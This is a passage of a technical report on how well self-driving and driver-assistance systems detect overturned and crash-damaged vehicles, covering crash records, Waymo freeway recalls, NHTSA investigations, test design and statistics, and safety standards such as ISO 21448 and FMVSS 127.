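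The record is even weaker because the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse. The 82% figure therefore does not cover an overturned truck at motorway speed, the most dangerous case in the calculation above.

The software also keeps changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven with earlier versions. Waymo responds to such objections that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, and both make rare failures hard to assess, because a software version may be replaced before it ever encounters an overturned truck.

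### Closed freeways

Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern closed freeway lanes. They are relevant because closures often separate traffic from crash scenes, although neither recall involves an overturned vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that marked a ramp as closed. Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

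According to the report, the cars in the Bay Area cases may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause would be a planning failure rather than a recognition failure. A car may detect every cone correctly and still cross the line because its planner rates something else as more dangerous.

In June, Waymo updated all 3,871 affected driving systems with software that was meant to recognise construction zones better, slow down in them and respond better to emergency vehicles there. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One car also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

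California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it still had no permanent fix.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents in October and November, so none of them affects its crash rate. But 11 incidents are too few to show that road workers are safe. Even if nearly one in four such entries ended in a crash, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. Three cars entering the same site also provide less evidence than three independent incidents.

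A separate recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. It resembles the Cruise bus collision of 2023, in which the software also mishandled an object once it was out of sight. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

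### Poor visibility

The most relevant investigation of driver assistance concerns ordinary vehicles in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in Teslas using FSD, which relies only on cameras. Sun glare, or something in the air such as dust or fog, had degraded the cameras' view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect this or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

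Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not report that any of those vehicles was in an unusual pose. Low sun is common, whereas most drivers will never approach an overturned truck at speed, so poor visibility probably causes many more missed vehicles than unusual poses do. The two could also occur together, and a detector that barely recognises a rotated truck in clear light could easily miss it in glare.

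According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to its system for detecting degraded visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026. In July, 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reported that the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA had demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone.

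### What public crash reports omit

US companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not how many miles the vehicles drive. IIHS points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, as well as incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had occurred.

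For rare failures, the larger gap is that these reports cover only crashes. A car that detects an overturned truck just in time to stop a metre short has nearly the same fault as one that hits it, but there is no crash to report. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves around it and hits a barrier. Waymo excludes these because police data on human drivers has the same limitation.

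Crash categories are also too broad. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, none of which is specific to collisions with an overturned or already damaged vehicle. An analyst could classify such a collision as a secondary crash or a rear-end crash.

Companies may also withhold details or lack them. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on but redacted other information. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify all relevant crashes because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

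### An order of priority

The evidence supports the following order, although the entries are judgements and not measurements:

| Priority | Failure | How often a car meets the situation | How likely the system is to fail | How likely failure is to cause a collision | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late or missed detection of an upright stationary vehicle on a fast road | Fairly often, mostly in jams | Low in clear daylight, higher at night or in glare | High | Very high |
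| 2 | Missing people, closed lanes or officers' signals at a crash scene | Occasionally | Moderate, judging by repeated incidents in 2026 | Moderate | Very high |
| 3 | Late or missed detection of an overturned vehicle on a fast road | Very rarely | Probably higher than for an upright vehicle | High | Very high |
| 4 | Wrong forecast for a towed, sliding or articulated vehicle | Rarely | Unknown | Moderate | Low in the known cases, higher at speed |
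| 5 | Badly fitting box around a damaged car | Often | High by strict laboratory standards | Low | Usually low |
| 6 | Wrong label on a vehicle in the right position | Often | Unknown | Very low | Usually low, but high if people are nearby |

Failure to recognise upright stationary vehicles matters most because cars encounter them far more often than overturned ones and a collision is equally severe. Much of the work on detecting upright vehicles also helps with overturned ones. A system that detects any large obstacle from 200 metres away, without needing to identify it, should brake for a truck whether it is upright or overturned.

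Failing to recognise people and closures at a crash scene ranks above failing to recognise an overturned vehicle, partly because one scene can put many people at risk. In the Fontana crash, the Tesla injured two people on the road beside the overturned truck. A car that recognises flares, cones or an officer's signal and slows down early also protects its own passengers, even if it never recognises the wreck. But a car may reach a wreck before anyone has marked it, so it still has to detect the wreck itself.

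The third and fourth places are the least certain. Overturned trucks could move up to second if they are ten times as common as estimated above. In the cases behind the Waymo and Cruise recalls of 2023 and 2024, wrong forecasts have so far caused only minor collisions, but all of those happened at low speed.

False alarms limit what developers can do about every entry in the table. Reducing missed detections is progress only if needless braking does not increase enough to cancel out the benefit.

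The order also depends on where a system drives. Hands-free driver assistance is used mostly on fast roads, by drivers who may not be watching, so stationary vehicles are its greatest danger. A driverless taxi limited to city streets rarely goes fast enough for hitting a truck to kill its passengers, so recognising the people around a wreck should come first.

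## Designing tests for rotated and damaged vehicles

Test cars encounter overturned trucks too rarely for developers to rely on chance, so testers have to create the encounters. One example is a box truck lying on its side across a motorway lane, as in the Taiwan crash. Most of the steps for testing this case also apply to crushed cars and towed pickups.

### Conditions of use and ranges

The developer starts by defining the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. In this example, a driverless car travels on motorways at up to 30 metres per second, by day and night, on dry roads and in moderate rain. The truck has already come to rest. Conditions outside the domain need a different test. If the car isn't meant to drive in snow, the developer tests whether it detects the snow and stops driving, rather than how well it detects trucks in snow.

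Published protocols already define some test conditions and vehicle targets. The *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* from ASEAN NCAP, Southeast Asia's car safety rating programme, requires at least 2,000 lux of light for daytime tests, at most 5 lux of background light for night tests, and 3.5 millimetres of rain an hour for rain tests. Its light truck target is 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 3.1 metres high. On its side across the road, a truck of this size would stand 2.2 metres high and block one lane and most of the next. The protocol also rules out driving parallel to direct sunlight, so a developer who followed it exactly would never test glare, which played a part in the Tesla FSD crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

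The next step is to choose what varies, and how far. These ranges are engineering judgements, not values from a standard:

| Parameter | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | 60 to 120 degrees, to either side | Flat on its side, or propped up by its load or a barrier |
| Pitch | −10 to 10 degrees | Sloping roads, or one end resting on debris |
| Yaw | Full circle | Roof, underside, front or back towards the car |
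| Distance | 250 metres down to 20 | The whole approach |
| Damage | None, dented box, torn box, spilled load | Changes in outline and surface |
| Lighting | Daylight, low sun, night, rain | Each condition in the domain, plus glare |
| Partial occlusion | 0 to 75% hidden | Includes a vehicle ahead that swerves away late |

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, distinguish edge cases, in which one parameter is extreme, from corner cases, in which several ordinary values combine to make a difficult case. A truck on its side in good light is an edge case, while an upright truck with a dented box, at dusk, in light rain and half hidden by a van, is a corner case. Testers therefore need to vary the parameters both one at a time and together. Rahmani and colleagues also recommend adding cases from expert knowledge to those found in data. Crash records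 show how trucks usually come to rest, and recovery crews could describe positions missing from those records.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Varying roll in steps of 10 degrees and yaw in steps of 30 degrees, with three values of pitch and four each of damage, lighting and occlusion, gives 32,256 combinations for a single truck model at one speed.

### Choosing which cases to run

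Uniform sampling covers rare poses as thoroughly as common ones, so it is useful for finding where the system fails. However, the average error it produces is a poor guide to road safety, as the 97% figure from random poses showed.

To estimate how often the system will fail on the road, testers have to sample each condition as often as it really occurs, or weight the results afterwards. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the overall probability of failure per encounter as

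$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in condition $i$ and $Op_i$ is the share of real encounters that fall in that condition. Suppose the car misses 0.5% of overturned trucks in daylight, 4% at night and 20% in low sun, and these conditions make up 70%, 25% and 5% of encounters. The overall rate is 0.35 + 1 + 1 = 2.35%. Uniform sampling over the three conditions would give 8.2%.

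The share of each type of encounter with an overturned truck is uncertain because nobody has counted many of them. Sampling by frequency is easier for ordinary hazards. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month test campaign that the insurer Swiss Re and its partners began on a German proving ground in 2023.

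Active search looks directly for whether and how a system can fail. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, compared it with random testing on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the testers add errors to where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. At 50 metres, the perceived distance is typically 2 metres off. In 2,000 runs with random errors, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle.

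Two search methods did find collisions, after about 1,000 training runs each. Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to choose errors that cause a crash, and rewards it for choosing likely ones. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these tended to follow a single pattern. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of its error sequences and learns to generate more like them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and much more likely to occur in practice.

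Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road, because both methods are designed to find failures. Search results can still help testers estimate the crash rate if they know how often the search picks each case compared with how often it occurs on the road. If the search picks case $x$ with probability $g(x)$ and the real probability is $Op(x)$, testers weight each failure by $Op(x)/g(x)$. For example, if the search picks low sun ten times as often as it occurs on the road, a failure in low sun counts as a tenth of a failure.

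Subset simulation is another way to estimate a small probability without waiting for random failures. It splits the failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose the car comes within 20 metres of the overturned truck in 10% of runs, within 10 metres in 10% of those, within 3 metres in 10% of those, and hits it in 10% of those. The probability of a collision is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001.$$

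A few hundred runs at each step can estimate this, whereas random testing would average one collision per 10,000 runs. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods that includes practitioners' comments, companies already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many parameters, and the overturned-truck scenario has at least seven.

Targeted tests are not always better at finding faults. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to show why. If a fault causes failure in a share $q$ of real encounters, the probability that $t$ random tests all miss it is $(1-q)^t$. Suppose a developer can afford 200 tests, and compares random sampling with dividing the tests equally among 20 conditions:

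| Fault | Chance that 200 random tests miss it | Chance that 10 tests in the right condition miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all trucks in low sun, when low sun is 1% of encounters | 37% | 0.1% |
| 2% of trucks in clear daylight, when clear daylight is 50% of encounters | 13% | 82% |

Equal division is much better at finding the rare, concentrated fault but much worse at finding the thinly spread one, which would cause twice as many failures on the road. It is therefore sensible to use each method for some of the tests and report the results separately.

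### Pairing each wreck with an intact vehicle

If a self-driving car fails to detect an overturned truck at 150 metres, it may also have failed to detect an upright one at that distance. To isolate the effect of pose, the tester runs each case twice, once with the truck on its side and once with it upright, keeping the truck, place, background and lighting the same. CrashD used the same approach to isolate the effect of damage, scanning each crashed car again after repair.

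Suppose a developer runs 300 pairs and records whether the system detects the truck in time:

| | Overturned truck detected | Overturned truck missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Upright truck detected** | 262 | 30 |
| **Upright truck missed** | 2 | 6 |

Without the upright trucks for comparison, all 36 misses in the right-hand column would look like failures to recognise a truck on its side. In six of those cases the system also missed the upright truck, so darkness or distance is the more likely cause of those misses. Overturning raises the miss rate by (30 − 2)/300, or about 9 percentage points.

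Testers can separate the effects of pose and damage by using four versions of each truck. Suppose the system first detects the truck at 220 metres when it is upright and intact, 205 when upright and damaged, 170 when overturned and intact, and 120 when overturned and damaged. Damage alone shortens the detection distance by 15 metres and overturning alone by 50. Together they shorten it by 100, more than the sum of 65, so each increases the other's effect.

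A perfectly matched pair isn't always possible. The light truck above is 3.1 metres high when upright and 2.2 metres high on its side, so it covers less of the image after it tips over. Adding an upright truck that is 2.2 metres high would show how much of the difference in results is due to size. Simulation software can also limit the tests. The BeamNG simulator automatically repaired any car that a program rotated, so Lehner and colleagues had to rotate whole accident scenes when they made CrashD. With the same restriction, a tester who wants a damaged, overturned truck would have to crash it so that it ends up on its side.

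### Sources of test material

No single source supplies a realistic truck, realistic damage and a car that can react to both:

| Source | Truck on its side | Crash damage | Can the test car react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered 3D objects | Any pose | Only if an artist models it | Yes, inside a driving simulator |
| Soft-body crash simulator | If the crash tips it over | Calculated quickly | Yes |
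| Finite-element crash model | Only if someone simulates a rollover | Calculated in most detail | Not directly |
| Real accident images | Whatever happened | Real | No |
| Closed-track target | If someone builds one | If someone builds it in | Yes |

**Rendered objects** are the cheapest way to cover every pose. Alcorn and colleagues checked the realism of their renders partly by building 116 pairs of pictures. For each pair, they took a real photograph, replaced the object with matching background, and rendered the 3D model there in the same pose. They judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs if shown alone. They also varied the lighting, which typically changed a classifier's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, although accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. These checks cover camera images but not lidar or radar data. A 3D model made for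 video games or advertising may also have a crudely drawn underside, which an overturned truck can expose.

**Soft-body simulators** such as BeamNG calculate how a vehicle's body bends in a crash. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, contrast BeamNG with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator whose vehicles stay rigid when they collide. They asked 50 people, who wore virtual-reality headsets most of the time, to rate the safety and realism of simulated drives in both programs. Such ratings can expose an obviously artificial scene, but they are weak evidence about sensors, because a person can't judge whether a dented door returns the right pattern of lidar points. To check that, a tester would have to compare lidar scans of a real wreck and its simulated copy.

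**Finite-element models** divide a vehicle into hundreds of thousands of small pieces and calculate the forces between them at each instant. Car makers use them to design crash structures. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) released 825 simulated crashes of complete vehicles in *CARCRASHNET*, based on a Toyota Yaris, a Dodge Neon and a Chevrolet Silverado pickup. For each vehicle, they varied the impact speed from 50 to 64 km/h and the thickness of two groups of front-end parts by up to 10%.

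The detailed Yaris model's peak force on the wall was about 15% higher than in published crash tests, and its impact was about 20% shorter. The shape of its crushed front looked much the same as in a second simulation program, but this comparison was made by eye and did not use scans of real wrecks. Shape was therefore checked less rigorously than force, although it matters more for lidar detection.

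Every crash in the dataset is also a frontal impact with a rigid wall. Elrefaie and colleagues acknowledge that it has no side, rear or rollover crashes, and it has no box truck, so it can't yet be used to test recognition of a truck on its side. It could supply crushed cars for a recognition test, but someone would first have to add paint, glass and reflective surfaces, then simulate the camera and lidar.

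The neural network CrashSolver could produce more simulated wrecks quickly. It predicts how each point on the vehicle moves, with a typical error of 22 millimetres for the Yaris and 62 for the Silverado compared with the full simulation. Both errors are well below the 15 centimetres between neighbouring rows of lidar points at 20 metres. But they are averages that include parts of the vehicle that barely deform, so errors in the crushed area may be larger.

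**Real accident images** show real damage, but the tester has to check whether they resemble what an approaching car would record. Investigators photograph wrecks from close up, usually after the emergency services have arrived, so their pictures are of little use for testing detection at 150 metres. Footage from cars that happened to drive towards a wreck is far better, but scarce. The tester also has to make sure that none of the images were in the detector's training data. A recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

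**Closed-track targets** are physical objects that a real car can drive at, usually soft, car-shaped dummies. AB Dynamics' *Soft Car 360 Revision G Product Specification* (2024) advertises that a car can hit its target at a closing speed of 144 km/h without damage, and that the latest revision has a better radar signature. ISO 19206-3 (ISO, 2021), a standard for such car targets, covers how they should appear to cameras, lidar and radar but sets no test speeds or pass marks.

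ASEAN NCAP also specifies soft trucks with the same height and ground clearance as upright trucks, and lists a "secondary collision" among its obstacle scenarios. To test how a vehicle responds to an overturned truck, a developer could build a soft target 6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high with a printed roof or underside. The developer could check the target's realism by parking a scrapped truck on its side next to the target, driving past both with a safety driver, and comparing the camera, lidar and radar data. A few targets still can't represent the variety of real trucks, and the protocol's tracks are flat and free of objects that might interfere with the sensors.

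A large track test can also include too few runs per car to show how often each car fails. The Chinese car platform Dongchedi tested 36 cars with driver assistance in 2025. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports that it closed a real highway for several days. According to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025), the cars passed 44 of 183 highway runs, in six scenarios with dummies and mock vehicles. These results are strong evidence that such systems often failed in these scenarios. But each car made only about five runs, so most cars attempted each scenario only once, and a single success is compatible with almost any failure rate.

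### What counts as passing

The most important criterion is that the system detects the truck reliably before the car has to start braking. If the car travels at speed $v$, takes a time $t$ to respond, brakes at a rate $a$ and should stop a distance $m$ short of the truck, then it needs stable detection by

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m.$$

At 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and a margin of 5 metres, a car needs 170 metres to stop with firm but controlled braking at 3 m/s², and 84 metres in an emergency stop at 7 m/s². A driverless car should be able to recognise a wreck from the longer distance, because a car that relies on emergency braking for every wreck has no grip in reserve if the road is wet.

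"Stable" also needs a definition, since a single detection is not enough for a tracker. The test could require the system to report an obstacle in the lane in at least nine of ten consecutive frames, and never lose it for more than 0.2 seconds afterwards. At ten frames a second, the car covers about 30 metres during those ten frames, so detection has to begin at around 200 metres. At that distance, a truck 2.2 metres high spans only 0.6 degrees vertically, and a lidar like the one used for KITTI would place one or two rows of points on it.

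Some systems can't meet this criterion with any software, so the developer has to fit better sensors or lower the car's speed. At 20 metres per second, the same calculation gives 82 metres, and detection has to begin at about 100 metres.

Each stage of testing needs its own criterion. The numbers here are examples:

| Stage | Material | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Rendered and real images, lidar scans | It detects the truck stably by 170 metres and places the near edge within 2 metres, whatever the label |
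| Tracker and prediction | Simulated or recorded approaches | It keeps one track and predicts that the truck will stay where it is |
| Whole system in simulation | Simulated approaches with other traffic | The car stops or changes lanes safely without exceeding 3 m/s² |
| Whole car on a track | Soft truck on its side | As in simulation, and at similar detection distances |
| Supervised driving on ordinary roads | Signs, bridges and normal traffic | It brakes hard for no reason less than once in 100,000 miles |

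The false alarm limit in the last row has to apply to the same software and confidence threshold as the other rows. Otherwise a developer could pass the early stages by lowering the threshold until the detector reports everything. It is useful to include difficult negative cases, such as an test with the overturned truck on the far side of a crash barrier, where the car may sensibly slow down but should not make an emergency stop.

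Dangerous driving can also pass a test if the pass criterion is too crude. Many simulation studies count a run as a success if the car stays in its lane. Birchler and colleagues show a car that meets this criterion while running a red light. For the overturned truck, "no collision" would also be too weak a criterion, because the car could avoid the truck by swerving into the path of a motorcycle.

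### Testing the whole car

A car can hit a truck even if its detector passes every image test. The cruise control in the Ford Mustang Mach-E, for example, is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles at motorway speeds, even when the sensors have detected them. Conversely, a lidar safety layer can stop a car for a truck that the neural network missed.

Warner and colleagues tested how much the planner affects whether position errors lead to crashes. They fed random position errors to the commercial planner and to a simple textbook one. The textbook planner crashed in 40.1% of runs and the commercial one in none. The detector's error rate alone would not have predicted either result.

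They also calculated whether the truck could have avoided each of the nine collisions that their second search method found. Avoiding four of them would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which the truck could not do. They classed the other five as planner failures. Developers can use the same calculation to decide which team has to fix a problem. A better detector won't help, for example, if the system detected the overturned truck at 180 metres and the car still hit it.

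The car's own actions also change what it detects. When it brakes, its nose dips and the truck shifts in the camera image. When it changes lanes, a different side of the truck comes into view. A fixed recording contains neither effect. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies on the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It cites evidence that tests on fixed recordings and tests in which the car can react may identify different inputs as causing failures.

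Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two kinds of error that come from simulating the whole car. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures, and one that is harder or unrealistic in some other way produces failures that never occur on the road. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driver assistance system. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both the realism of the sensor data and the car's behaviour. Making a simulated truck photorealistic is therefore not enough to show that a car that stops for it would also stop on the road.

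Zhao and colleagues suggest a direct statistical check of whether simulated results match real ones. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. The calculation gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

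This check works poorly for rare failures, because a small real-world sample will usually contain none. The rates can also match even when the failures differ. For the overturned truck, it would be more informative to reproduce each track run in simulation and compare the distances at which the system detects the target.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its computer receives simulated surroundings. The car might brake for a simulated truck, for example. This tests its brakes, tyres and computer safely at full speed, but not how its sensors respond to a real truck.

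### How many trials are enough

The calculation that limited what Waymo's record shows about overturned trucks also sets the number of tests. If the system misses no trucks in $n$ independent trials, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no misses in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%. Bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Every miss makes the requirement larger:

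| Misses | Trials needed for a bound of 1% | Trials needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The developer has to set the number of trials in advance. A developer who keeps adding trials after each miss until the result looks good enough will sometimes pass a system that should fail.

The bound holds only for the kind of case the testers sampled. If 3,000 rendered trucks produce no misses, the miss rate for rendered trucks is probably below 0.1%, but the rate for real ones remains unknown. Splitting the trials among conditions also loosens the bound. If the 300 trials are spread equally over ten lighting and weather conditions, each condition has only 30, and its bound is about 10%.

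Track tests almost never reach such numbers. ASEAN NCAP passes a car that succeeds in two of three runs. A car that hits the target one time in five would pass with a probability of

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.90.$$

A few dozen track runs may be reasonable for comparing cars on sale, but they can't show that a failure is rare. They are best used to check a simulator, which can then supply the thousands of runs needed.

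Successive video frames do not count as separate trials. During a five-second approach at ten frames a second, the camera takes 50 pictures of the same truck, in the same light and against the same background. If the detector misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. A rough formula for the number of independent trials in $n$ frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

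where $k$ is the number of frames per approach and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Six approaches give 300 frames, but at a correlation of 0.9 these are worth only about seven independent trials. With no misses, the upper bound is then about 36% instead of 1%.

Large datasets can also contain fewer independent examples than their size suggests. CrashD contains about 23,500 damaged cars from about 3,840 simulated crashes, because Lehner and colleagues recorded each batch of wrecks in ten arrangements. The cars represent only 19 models. The 825 crashes in CARCRASHNET involve just three vehicles. If a detector has trouble with one particular truck, perhaps because its roof is plain white, 100 runs with that truck will mostly repeat one finding. Each complete approach should therefore count as one trial, and the trucks, liveries, roads and lighting should differ as much as possible between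 trials.

### Retesting after a fix

Adding the failures a test finds to the training data will almost certainly improve the result when the test is run again, but part of the improvement may be memorisation. After Alcorn and colleagues retrained a classifier on unusual poses, the share of pictures it got wrong with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 87.8% to 1.9% for objects it had trained on, but only from 48.2% to 33.3% for new ones.

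Before the first test, developers can divide the vehicles into two groups, one for finding and fixing faults and one for the final measurement. They have to divide them by vehicle model rather than by picture, or the same truck, seen from a slightly different angle, ends up in both groups. Once engineers have used a failure from the second group to change the software, that vehicle belongs in the first group, and the next measurement needs a new vehicle in its place.

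Old failures are still worth keeping to check that a fault has not returned. Warner and colleagues grouped the failures from their stress tests into three typical patterns of position errors. Replaying these patterns in the same and similar scenarios caused collisions again. Passing such a replay shows that a known fault is gone, but not how many others remain.

After each fix, the developer has to rerun the upright halves of the pairs and the false alarm test, as well as the tests on overturned trucks. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, and adding an "unknown" class to one detector made it slightly worse at finding ordinary trucks. The model that Zhao and colleagues use leaves out this risk because it assumes, for simplicity, that a fix removes one fault and adds none.

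## Safety standards, approval and monitoring after release

Voluntary engineering standards describe how a developer should handle a known weakness, and government rules determine whether the car may be sold. A regulator could use either to ask about an overturned truck, but as of December 2026 none of the main government rules is known to require a test with one.

### What the engineering standards ask for

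The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A network that misses a truck on its side may have no such fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise from the limitations of a system that is working as designed. In that standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes such a limitation. Here it is a truck lying across the lane with its roof towards a car approaching at motorway speed.

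ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Once testers find that the car misses overturned trucks, that scenario moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. The developer then has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and keep looking for other hazardous scenarios that are still unknown.

The developer must define "acceptable", because the standard gives no number. Suppose the limit is 0.1 serious or fatal crashes per billion miles from this cause. The earlier comparison of failures assumed 100 encounters per billion miles, a 50% chance that a miss causes a collision and a 70% chance that the collision seriously injures or kills someone. With those figures, the highest tolerable miss rate is

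$$p_f = \frac{0.1}{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.0029,$$

or about one truck in 350. Demonstrating this takes about 1,050 independent trials without a miss. If overturned trucks are ten times as common as assumed, it takes about 10,500.

If the car misses more trucks than that, the developer can improve its perception, for example with a lidar algorithm that detects any large obstacle, or restrict where and how fast it drives. In a Level 2 system the developer can also rely on the driver, but the Ford crashes show that this safeguard can be weak.

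ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements specific to machine learning. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner and with less formal agreement than a full standard.) It treats the training and test data as parts of the system that need their own requirements. For the truck, the developer would specify which roll angles, truck types and lighting the data must cover, check that the data covers them, and keep the test trucks out of the training set. The coverage check matters because even ten million road images provide no evidence about overturned trucks if none of them shows a truck's roof from the road.

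UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case but does not set a road test or a pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. A useful indicator here would be how often the car first detects a stationary obstacle too late to stop with controlled braking.

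A developer could follow all three standards in good faith and still never consider overturned trucks. The standards are more useful once somebody has found a weakness, because the developer must then fix it, restrict the car's use or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A worked safety case

Take a driverless car that uses motorways at up to 30 metres per second. Its developer claims that collisions with overturned trucks will cause at most 0.1 serious or fatal crashes per billion miles. All the evidence here is invented:

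| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets at most 100 overturned trucks per billion miles | Crash statistics and recovery companies' records | Could be wrong by a factor of ten |
| It misses fewer than one simulated truck in 350 | No misses in 1,050 independent simulated approaches, using truck models kept out of training | Truck types that nobody modelled |
| **Weakest step: it detects real trucks as well as simulated ones** | 30 track runs at a soft target without a miss, and sensor recordings of one scrapped truck | Too few real trucks |
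| After detecting a truck, it stops or changes lanes safely | Simulated approaches with other traffic, and track runs | Unusual traffic around the wreck |
| The developer will notice if any of this is wrong | Logs of late detections and hard braking | A car can't log a truck it never detected |

The strong results from the simulated trials count only if the simulator models real trucks accurately. On their own, 30 track runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate the car would cause about 3.3 serious or fatal crashes per billion miles, 33 times the limit.

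The true rate is probably much lower. If the simulator predicts the detection distance in each track run to within a few metres, that is better evidence than the number of successes alone. But the soft target and the simulated truck could share a flaw. For example, both might reflect laser light more evenly than a dirty aluminium roof does, and extra simulated runs would not reveal this, however many there were.

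The developer could record more scrapped trucks, of different makes and in different weather. Until that evidence exists, the sensible restriction is to keep the car off motorways. Limiting it to 20 metres per second there would shorten its stopping distance, but driving that slowly on a motorway is also hazardous.

### The US emergency-braking rule

By contrast, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 prescribes tests. NHTSA issued it in 2024 for cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to avoid any contact with a stopped vehicle. At 10 to 80 km/h (6 to 50 mph), the car must do so by itself. At 70 to 100 km/h (43 to 62 mph), the test driver also presses the brake, one second after the collision warning. NHTSA may test at any speed in these ranges, so a carmaker can't tune the system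 to a single speed.

At speeds up to 145 km/h (90 mph), the system must still brake when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, but the standard does not specify how much it must brake.

The test is easy in several ways. The target is a dummy vehicle in the middle of the lane, with its rear towards the approaching car. The tester must hold a steady speed and course from five seconds before contact, or 111 metres away at 80 km/h. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, and nothing else stands within 7.4 metres of the car's path. Tests may not be run in rain, in fog or towards a low sun.

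An overturned truck doesn't fit the standard's definitions either. A "lead vehicle" is a test device ahead of the car in the same lane and "facing the same direction". The dummy's overall shape may not be distorted by more than 25 millimetres, presumably to keep the target in good condition through repeated use. A bonnet pushed back by half a metre is distorted by 20 times that limit. The standard therefore has no overturned, sideways or damaged target, and its wording nearly rules one out.

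The standard defines emergency braking broadly, as a system that detects imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users". A lawyer might argue that this includes a truck on its side, but the braking requirements mention only lead vehicles and pedestrians.

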